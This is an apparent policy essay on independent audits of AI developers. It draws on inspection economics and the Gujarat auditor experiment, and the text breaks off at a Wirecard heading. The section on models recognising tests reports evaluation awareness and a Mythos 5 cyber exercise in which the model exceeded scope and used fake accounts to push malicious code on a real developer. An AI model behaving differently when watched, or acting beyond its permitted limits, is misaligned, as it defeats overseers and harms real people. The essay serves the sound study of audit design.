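An auditor who watches a developer's staff test a model learns how carefully they work when observed. If the developer knew the date a month ahead, it could also have filled gaps in its records, rehearsed its staff and postponed work it didn't want the auditor to see. Even if everything the auditor sees is genuine, it may not be typical of the rest of the year.

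### When an inspection deters

Suppose a company gains $g$ by cutting a corner, such as skipping a safety test to release a model sooner, and loses $F$ if an inspector catches it. If inspectors arrive at random with probability $q$, the company expects to lose $qF$, so it behaves well when

$$qF \geq g$$

If a company gains $g = 1$ from a violation and faces a penalty of $F = 20$ when caught, a 5% chance of inspection is enough to deter it. If inspectors miss half of the violations, the chance has to be 10%. An announced inspection deters the company only while it lasts, because the company knows that the chance of inspection, $q$, is zero on every other day.

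Nobody knows $F$, the loss from being caught, for an AI developer. The White House accord has no penalties, so a developer caught cutting corners would lose mainly customers, reputation and perhaps some of its share price. If that loss were only three times the gain from cutting corners, inspectors would have to be present a third of the time to deter it. Evaluators embedded in a company for weeks or months can come close to that, but only for what they have permission to see.

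### Air, hospitals and kitchens

Air-quality monitoring in the United States provides a natural experiment in announced inspection. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many stations measure particle pollution only every sixth day, and publishes the dates for the coming year. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Between 2001 and 2013, pollution near 1,193 stations was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap near stations that measured every day. When a station closed, the gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that would have been monitored.

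Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, as they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue air quality warnings, which urge people to drive less and save energy. The average gap of 1.6% is small, but a county contains thousands of polluters whom nobody fully controls. An AI developer can much more easily make itself look good for a week.

Inspectors can also change behaviour without giving notice, just by being there. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends inspectors unannounced for about a week. At 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, 7.03% of Medicare patients admitted during an inspection week died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22). In major teaching hospitals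 the gap was 0.38 points. Rates of several specific complications did not change significantly, so it is unclear what the staff did differently. After the first morning, hospital staff knew the inspectors were there. If an auditor arrives unannounced at an AI company and stays for a month, the staff will likewise know they are being audited for nearly all of the visit.

Food safety inspections provide the best direct comparison of announced and surprise visits. In May 2020, because of the pandemic, Maricopa County in Arizona began inspecting kitchens in places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video at agreed times. Most other food businesses continued to get surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compares 619 establishments that switched to video with 13,660 that did not. Because a camera shows less than a visit does,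 the study focuses on five rules that both kinds of inspection check with a physical test, such as a thermometer reading. The scheduled inspections found 53% fewer violations of these rules, and the decrease fully reversed when surprise visits resumed. Across all rules, the first surprise visit after the switch found 25% more violations than the average before it, which suggests that the kitchens had also become less careful.

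The effect may be different for AI developers than for kitchens, but its size is worrying. If notice halved an AI auditor's chance of detecting a problem, even the thorough audit in the earlier example would lose more than half of its value.

Even very short notice may change what an inspector finds. In Las Vegas, inspectors often visit several food businesses in the same building on one day, and those inspected later can guess that an inspector is coming. Makofske found that the same establishment received 21% more demerits, and 31% more citations for critical violations, on days when it was inspected first. The difference came from violations that staff can fix quickly.

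A randomised trial in Denmark, however, found no benefit from surprise inspections. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues gave 23 public hospitals an inspection date. Inspectors visited 11 as scheduled and the other 12 about three months early. The hospitals inspected early met the standards 0.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval rules out a gap much above 2.5 points.

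This was a well-designed trial, but the hospitals had little reason to prepare. The organisers had agreed not to publish the results or let them affect accreditation, so $F$ was close to zero. A developer about to sell shares to the public has far more to gain from a good inspection result.

A company can also prepare for a particular inspector. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant reported 27% more violations than returning ones. Jin and Lee attribute this partly to restaurants learning what each inspector cares about and partly to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit. METR has now reviewed Anthropic several times, so it knows the company better than a new auditor would, but Anthropic also knows what METR tends to look for.

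### The case for giving notice

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argued that secrecy can backfire when incentives are weak. He compared exams with speed traps, and the same reasoning applies to audits. Suppose a developer can cut a corner in any of 50 weeks, again with $g = 1$ and $F = 20$, and the auditor can visit for only one week. If the auditor keeps the week secret, the chance of a visit in any given week is 2%. Cutting the corner then gains the developer 1 at an expected loss of 0.4, so it does so all year. If the auditor announces the week, the developer complies for that one week.

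With three weeks of visits, the expected loss rises to 1.2. Secrecy then protects all 50 weeks and an announcement only three. In an earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), Lazear gives the general condition. With $G$ visits spread over $Z$ weeks, announcing them deters more than secrecy when

$$\frac{G}{Z}F < g < F$$

Police sometimes choose the time and place of a crackdown at random and then publicise it. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed that this can be the best use of limited police resources, and found support for their theory in Belgian traffic data.

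Lazear's condition may well describe AI audits today, since auditors are few and penalties weak. But he was asking how to change behaviour, and he noted that using tests to gather information would need a different model. The information matters more to readers of audit reports. In the one-week example, announcing the visit improves behaviour slightly but creates much more false assurance. The auditor finds nothing wrong and issues a clean report on a developer that cut corners for the other 49 weeks. A secret visit deters nobody, but the auditor is sure to arrive while the developer is cutting corners.

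Inspectors also give notice for practical reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announces inspections of American factories only in particular programmes and cases, to make sure the right records and staff will be available. It usually warned foreign factories in advance until May 2025, when it decided to make more of those visits unannounced. FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022) mentions unreliable transport and the need for escorts in restricted zones as reasons for the old practice. Even with advance warning, the FDA found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, though the warning may have hidden many others.

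An auditor who arrived at an AI company unannounced would probably spend the first few days waiting for a laptop, permissions and somebody who could explain the code. A developer can arrange all of that in advance without learning which records the auditor will ask for. Another compromise is to give short notice. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, Australia now requires short-notice inspections for all its hospitals, and the notice might be 48 hours.

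Advance notice does more harm the more a company can change before the audit. With 48 hours' notice, a developer could fill in a test log, coach an engineer or take permissions away from its internal agents. It could also tighten the filters around a large model, but it could hardly retrain the model to remove a dangerous ability. Auditors therefore lose little by announcing tests of a fixed model in advance, but much more by announcing an inspection of daily practice.

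### Volkswagen

A company can cheat on an audit without advance notice if its product can recognise the test. Regulators used to test diesel cars mainly in laboratories, where a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised these conditions from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road.

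In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, taken with portable instruments on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted using software to cheat on emissions tests in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

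Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions in ordinary use. Surprise laboratory tests would not have worked, because the cars' software would have recognised those too.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test detector on purpose, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the company intending it, so the developer may be as misled as the auditor. Keeping the audit date from staff doesn't prevent this, because the model recognises tests from details of the task itself, such as an oddly convenient password or a company that seems to have no history.

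Modern models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts and asked 12 models which came from tests and which from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would achieve 50%. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest from each company did best.

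Asking models whether they are being tested shows whether they can recognize a test when prompted. It is harder to establish whether they suspect one unprompted, because they may not mention it. In September 2025, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, that model indicated that it had noticed a test about 13% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives later figures from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of tests, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An auditor who counted only these disclosures would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

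The latest published rate is higher still. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from early December, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. These figures come from different tests and measure different things, so they don't form a clear trend. A model can also consider that a task might be a test without concluding that it is one.

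Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and some evidence suggests it does. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals that Sonnet 4.5 seemed to use to recognise tests, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its good results did not come only from recognising tests. Anthropic could not rule out that this recognition partly explained the model's low rates of deception in tests.

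A model that believes it is in a test can also behave worse. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

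Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on bad grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the investigators, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones in a test could make the same mistake when deployed.

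An auditor therefore can't correct a good result by subtracting a fixed amount. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may have come from better training or from the models getting better at recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI are closest to the evidence, so if they can't settle this, a bank reading a summary can't either.

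### Seeing an ordinary day

The remedies for a company that prepares are not always remedies for a model that recognises tests.

| Remedy | Against a company that prepares | Against a model that recognises tests | Closest current engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise access | Good for anything staff can fix quickly | Little use | None publicly known to include a right to it |
| Review triggered by an event | Good if the company doesn't control the trigger or the evidence | Good if the event happened in real use | METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, by invitation |
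| Continuous monitoring | Good for whatever the monitor covers | Fairly good, since it covers real use | METR's embedded team at Anthropic, though its staff cannot watch everything |
| Examination of past logs | Very good if nobody could have altered them | Very good for logs of real use | METR's work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |

Unannounced access is the remedy furthest from current practice. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing of an assessment. Apollo must warn OpenAI before some staff conversations, so those conversations can't be unannounced. METR's staff at Anthropic have internal tools of their own and can probably examine some things without asking anyone to prepare them, which may be more useful than a right to make unannounced visits.

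Brundage and colleagues suggest new releases and serious incidents as triggers for a review. The Hugging Face attack led to such a review, but on OpenAI's terms. A contract could instead give the auditor the right to start a review within, say, a week of any serious incident. The auditor would still have to hear about the incident, and the developer may be the only one who knows about it.

Continuous monitoring suits things that change quickly, such as the behaviour of a developer's public AI service. Brundage and colleagues would keep periodic, deeper audits for slower-moving matters such as governance and safety culture. Monitoring may not have to be continuous. Zou found that around stations that measured pollution every third day instead of every sixth, the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance, even though the dates were still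 public. Internal use of models is harder to monitor because the developer has to share the data. AISI also warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

Past logs are useful because the company and the model produced them before anyone knew what the auditor would ask. After the Mythos 5 incident, AISI reviewed about 40,000 transcripts of its own earlier tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Logs of real use would be better for an auditor who suspects that a model behaves well only in tests. Apollo's access to such logs at OpenAI is still in dispute.

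Missing logs can be informative. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American pollution monitors for signs that local operators had switched them off at convenient times, and found clusters of suspect monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor of an AI developer could similarly check whether gaps in the monitoring records coincide with risky training runs or hurried releases.

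Old records are weak evidence if somebody can rewrite them, as Bernard Madoff's firm did with its trading records. A developer could guard against this by giving the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the day's logs at the end of each day. The auditor could then choose months later which days to read, and any change made after the fingerprint would show. The fingerprint would not protect against false entries made on the day. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified some of their own records, so the logging system has to be protected from the models as well as the managers.

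## Who chooses, pays and edits the auditor?

Tamper-proof logs and surprise visits achieve little if the auditor doesn't want to report what they reveal. In most audit markets, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one next year if it dislikes the report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

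### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 a court order has made Gujarat's more polluting factories hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could decertify any who filed false reports, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

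Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to try a different system for two years. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants into it and left the other 240 in the old one. Under the new system:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Plants knew when the auditor was coming but got no notice of these *back-checks*.
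4. In the second year, the auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors often reported that plants met pollution limits when they did not. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors seem to have invented readings just below the limit, since 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of back-check readings. Across all pollutants, the share of readings that falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit fell from about 29% under the old system to about 5% under the new one.

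Several firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

Some plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, although capping a few extreme readings reduces the gap to between 0.11 and 0.14. The fall was mostly in water pollution. The effects on air pollution and on the share of readings within legal limits were too small to distinguish from chance. Plants far above the limit made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator seldom took severe action against the rest. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was below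 one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them, so they may achieve little under an accord without penalties.

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the four changes separately, so the effect of each one is unknown. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had some separate effect. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, and they argue that the parts of the package depend on one another.

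A simple model shows why they might. Suppose that keeping a client is worth $V$ to an auditor, and that a critical report lowers the chance of keeping it by $s$. Suppose also that somebody exposes an omission with probability $b$, and that the auditor then loses $L$. A purely self-interested auditor reports the problem when

$$bL \geq sV$$

For illustration, let $V = 10$ and $L = 20$, in millions of dollars, and let $s = 0.3$. Criticising the client then costs the auditor 3 million on average. If somebody exposes an omission 2% of the time, hiding the problem costs only 0.4 million, so the auditor hides it. If back-checks raise $b$ to 20%, hiding it costs 4 million, so the auditor reports it. Under random assignment, the client can't drop the auditor, so $s$ is close to zero and even rare back-checks are enough. A higher fee helps only if the auditor might lose it.

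The experiment doesn't show how large these effects would be for AI. Gujarat's auditors made up numbers, a much cruder failure than anything in METR's published reviews. Back-checking was also easy because a second team could measure the same chimney, whereas no instrument can check METR's judgment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. But for an evaluator funded by donations, $V$ could be the chance to be invited back for another review rather than money.

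### Who controls the report

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, which differ in their access and in who controls publication. According to CNA, evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio wider rights after that review. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights.

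OpenAI has no public tiers. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, gives OpenAI's account of its standard practice. The table uses that account for the three assessors other than Transluce.

| Engagement | Who pays for the evaluator's work | Who approves staff | Veto or redaction | Can the evaluator disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
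| METR at Anthropic | METR | Unclear | No veto; Anthropic can redact narrow, predefined categories | Yes, and say whether they were justified |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic must approve publication | Unclear |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information | Yes, if restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |
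| METR at OpenAI | METR | Unclear | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Yes, if they are major |
| Apollo and Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI redacts confidential information | Yes, if they are major |

OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are sensible, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference. It would help to require the company to give an independent party its reasons for rejecting someone.

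The agreement has something close to this for disputes over redactions. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also go to the committee directly if that process isn't enough. The committee will receive the complete findings, including those about internal models that Transluce can't publish, so at least one group outside management can compare the original with the public version.

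Developers can also control a report by delaying it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's principles for outside assessments, which give developers time to fix problems before publication. This is normal for security flaws, because publishing them early would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that, say, managers ignored a warning. Without a deadline, developers can use the time allowed for fixes to block publication indefinitely. METR proposed in October that developers commit to timely publication, according to CNA.

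The companies settled on these terms only recently. In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently softened its position with some evaluators, and a week later it announced that it could not veto METR's findings.

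Older contracts gave developers more power. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. So a veto right doesn't necessarily soften a report, at least when the reviewer has a reputation to protect and the verdict is fairly favourable. It is still bad for readers, who would probably never have heard about a review that Anthropic blocked.

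### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reason to want some control, because an embedded evaluator sees information that would be valuable to a rival and may later work for that rival. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR for this reason, though it will generally try to share it when the risk assessment requires it. Binding agreements also keep the embedded team's work from other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

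Hackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from four developers would be a more attractive target than any one developer, unless its security is as good as theirs.

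Many redactions remove little that the reader needs. In March, METR (2026) described and assessed five redactions in connection with its review of Anthropic's sabotage report. Anthropic had justified four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR quibbled with a label but thought that disclosing the material would in all five cases have hurt Anthropic without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. Such statements are useful because they let readers discount the missing passages without seeing them.

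The November redactions were much more serious, removing most of METR's best evidence. METR quotes Anthropic as saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster, and so increase the risk METR was worried about.

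McCandlish may well be right about the roadmap. But the same facts were both the trade secret and the evidence, so even a narrow redaction rule, honestly applied, could remove most of what a reader needed. METR did its best by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. A better solution would be to show the full report to a second qualified reader who has no stake in the first reader's judgment. For example, Toby Ord's disagreement with METR about the rate of progress might have been much easier to resolve if somebody who shared his doubts could have read the redacted material.

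### Accenture and the open letter

The Accenture evaluators that Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 will come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for now, but wrote that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that it is awkward to announce one arrangement and state a preference for another in the same post.

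More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the same day, and the number of signatories later passed 200. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists their minimum conditions. An evaluator should not belong to or be governed by a frontier AI company, have "other significant commercial business" with one, or accept any reward that depends on its findings. The letter also calls for protection from retaliation.

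Accenture could satisfy the condition about rewards if Anthropic pays it the same whatever it finds. Its other business with Anthropic is the bigger difficulty, because a finding that Claude is unsafe would damage a product that Accenture is helping to sell. Two investments of $1 billion suggest that both companies consider the relationship important. One could still argue that this business isn't "significant" to a firm as large as Accenture, since the quoted condition doesn't define the word.

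Under Anthropic's own criteria for independence, published four weeks later, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets these criteria, but the Faculty team that will write the report may not, because Anthropic pays for its work.

Accenture's size might also protect it from pressure, since a firm with many clients depends less on each one. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that Accenture will offer similar evaluations to other developers, and that Anthropic will use other evaluators. But the Gujarat auditors also had many clients, with up to 15 plants per team. Duflo and colleagues explain that a reputation for leniency helps an auditor win the next client. If Accenture hopes to sell evaluations to the whole industry,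 other developers will be watching how it treats Anthropic.

### Dependence without payment

An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs their permission for privileged access. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know this access "comes at a cost", even if nobody mentions it.

The best evidence that this affects what evaluators write comes from METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report on the Hugging Face attack, and the evaluators edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But according to The Indian Express, they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents also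 influenced their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

This admission was unusually candid, and the motive was decent. A harsher report might have meant no outside investigation of the next incident, at OpenAI or anywhere else. In the model above, even an honest evaluator can face a large $V$ if it believes its access protects the public. Readers can discount a report if they know a company paid for it, but it's much less obvious how far to discount the tone of a report by people who were trying to keep future investigations possible.

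More donations wouldn't remove this pressure. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees, but it still needs their permission to enter their offices. One proposal in the negotiations could make this dependence worse. To stop leaks, the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the bar covered whole organisations and not just individuals, an evaluator would have only one source of access and could lose it by offending that developer. METR's separate team at Anthropic looks like a better way to protect secrets.

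Evaluators' career prospects can also affect their independence. Frontier developers often want to hire the people who can evaluate frontier models, and can offer them better pay and more computing power than a nonprofit can. The possibility of such a job can affect how an evaluator words a criticism, even if nobody has promised them one. Hiring evaluators from developers also causes problems, because a former employee may review a safeguard that they or their friends designed.

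The field is also small, and people in it often know each other. The Straits Times reports that critics including David Sacks have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. One older tie is indirect. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of Dario Amodei.

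A tie like this doesn't show that METR softened its findings, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about Anthropic's research threshold. A subtler risk is that people who share friends and a way of thinking about AI may also share blind spots. A second evaluator from outside the circle might catch what they miss, which a disclosure form can't do.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, the Free Press Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. The reports did not identify the material or the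 organisation, and the Journal did not connect the dismissals with Korbak's work as the contact for the Hugging Face investigators.

The three researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's board members and several of its safety bodies, warning that the dismissals could discourage employees from speaking openly about risks. On 9 October OpenAI replied that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI's statement that the investigation had found a breach that went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI declined to give details, as employers usually do.

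Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company that lets evaluators in has to be able to punish leaks, or it will soon stop letting them in. But the effect on other employees depends little on who is right. An engineer who wonders whether to mention something odd to an Apollo researcher now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over material that reached an outside safety group. Because nobody outside has seen which disclosures were allowed, it is safest for the engineer to say nothing.

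OpenAI could reduce this fear by publishing a rule on what employees may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. Anthropic has taken a step toward this by specifying that its staff may not share customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture with METR's embedded team. CNA reports that METR has also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would protect employees who are unsure of the rules.

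### Other ways to hire an auditor

Anthropic likens embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank can't send examiners home if it dislikes their conclusions, because they answer to the regulator, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw.

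Changing who pays for audits would be the most affordable reform. Anthropic and Accenture together plan to invest at least $400 million a year, though not all of it will go on audits. Annual audits of all six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $60 million even at $10 million each, which is ten times Brundage and colleagues' minimum for an AAL-2 audit. The companies could pay this into a common pool, but that would make little difference if they also chose the auditors, and a company that disliked a report could stop contributing.

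Under a compulsory levy, developers could no longer threaten to stop paying their auditors. The levy would need a law, and whoever spends the money would choose the auditors. A government that wants faster AI development might prefer lenient auditors, and one with a grudge against a particular company might prefer harsh ones. An independent body with a fixed income from the levy, and members whom no single administration can replace, would be less exposed to both kinds of pressure.

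Insurers could also hire the auditor. An insurer that must pay for the damage a model does has a financial reason to want the audit to find problems, and can charge a careless developer more. This would probably work best for ordinary losses, such as a faulty agent that deletes a customer's files. Insurers cap what they will pay, so they have much less reason to investigate a catastrophe that would cost far more than the cap. An insurer might also keep the audit private, so that the public would learn only that the developer had insurance.

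Cooling-off periods address the conflicts of interest that arise when people move between auditors and developers. The people who lead an evaluation could agree not to work for that developer for, say, two years afterwards, and developers' former staff could wait just as long before reviewing their own work. Some good people would refuse the job on these terms, and the field already has too few of them. Applying the rule only to those who sign the report would keep most of the benefit, because they have the final say on its wording.

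Random assignment removes the client's choice, but it requires a pool of qualified auditors. If only three organisations are competent to audit a frontier developer, and the developer may reject one on security grounds, the draw could be between only two. Drawing a new auditor every year would also waste much of what the previous one had learned about the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where getting to know the client takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing.

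Back-checks are the part of the Gujarat system that AI developers could adopt soonest. A second evaluator could repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests and reread a sample of the same records. This would need the developer's permission, but not a new law or a long list of auditors. On their own, back-checks give auditors only a weak incentive to report accurately, since an auditor who wants to be rehired by the client still gains from a reputation for leniency. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat could not compete for the plants they checked, because the rules assigned them to a different class of factory. In AI, a government body such as Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to that position. Duflo and colleagues still warned that over more than two years the checkers might begin to collude with the auditors. That risk should be taken seriously in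 AI, where most of the evaluators know one another.

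## How did audits and ratings fail in finance?

For more than a century, companies have paid their own auditors and people have argued about whether this makes the auditors too friendly. Failures in finance are unusually well documented because investors who lose money sue and legislators hold inquiries. In each case below, someone with professional standing vouched for something untrue, usually for years.

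### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, certified every year that the accounts of Enron, a Texan energy company, fairly presented its finances. The accounts left out large debts and losses that Enron had moved into partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, Andrew Fastow. American accounting rules let a company leave such a partnership out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the partnership and had provided at least 3% of its capital. At least one of Enron's partnerships failed this test. Others were supposed to cover Enron's investment losses but held mostly Enron shares, so the protection shrank when Enron needed it. A committee of Enron's board later found that these deals had added almost $1 billion to reported profits over five quarters.

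Andersen must have known about the partnerships, because it had advised on them. According to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002), the committee put Andersen's fees for this advice at $5.7 million. The committee also thought that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities as auditor and had not told the board its concerns about Enron's controls. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's business.

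Andersen (2002) replied that Enron's executives and board had devised the partnerships and that their bad decisions had brought the company down. This is true, but Andersen had said the accounts were fair, and investors had relied on its judgment.

It is harder to show that the consulting fees caused the failure. The Congressional Research Service (2002) treated this as an open question, and the $25 million audit fee alone might have made Andersen lenient. Congress restricted consulting by auditors without waiting for an answer.

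The first people to doubt Enron had only its published accounts. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, bet against the company, and in March 2001 a Fortune journalist asked how it made its money. An Enron accountant, Sherron Watkins, warned the chairman that August, and by December Enron was bankrupt. Andersen, its auditor, had shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

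### Wirecard and EY

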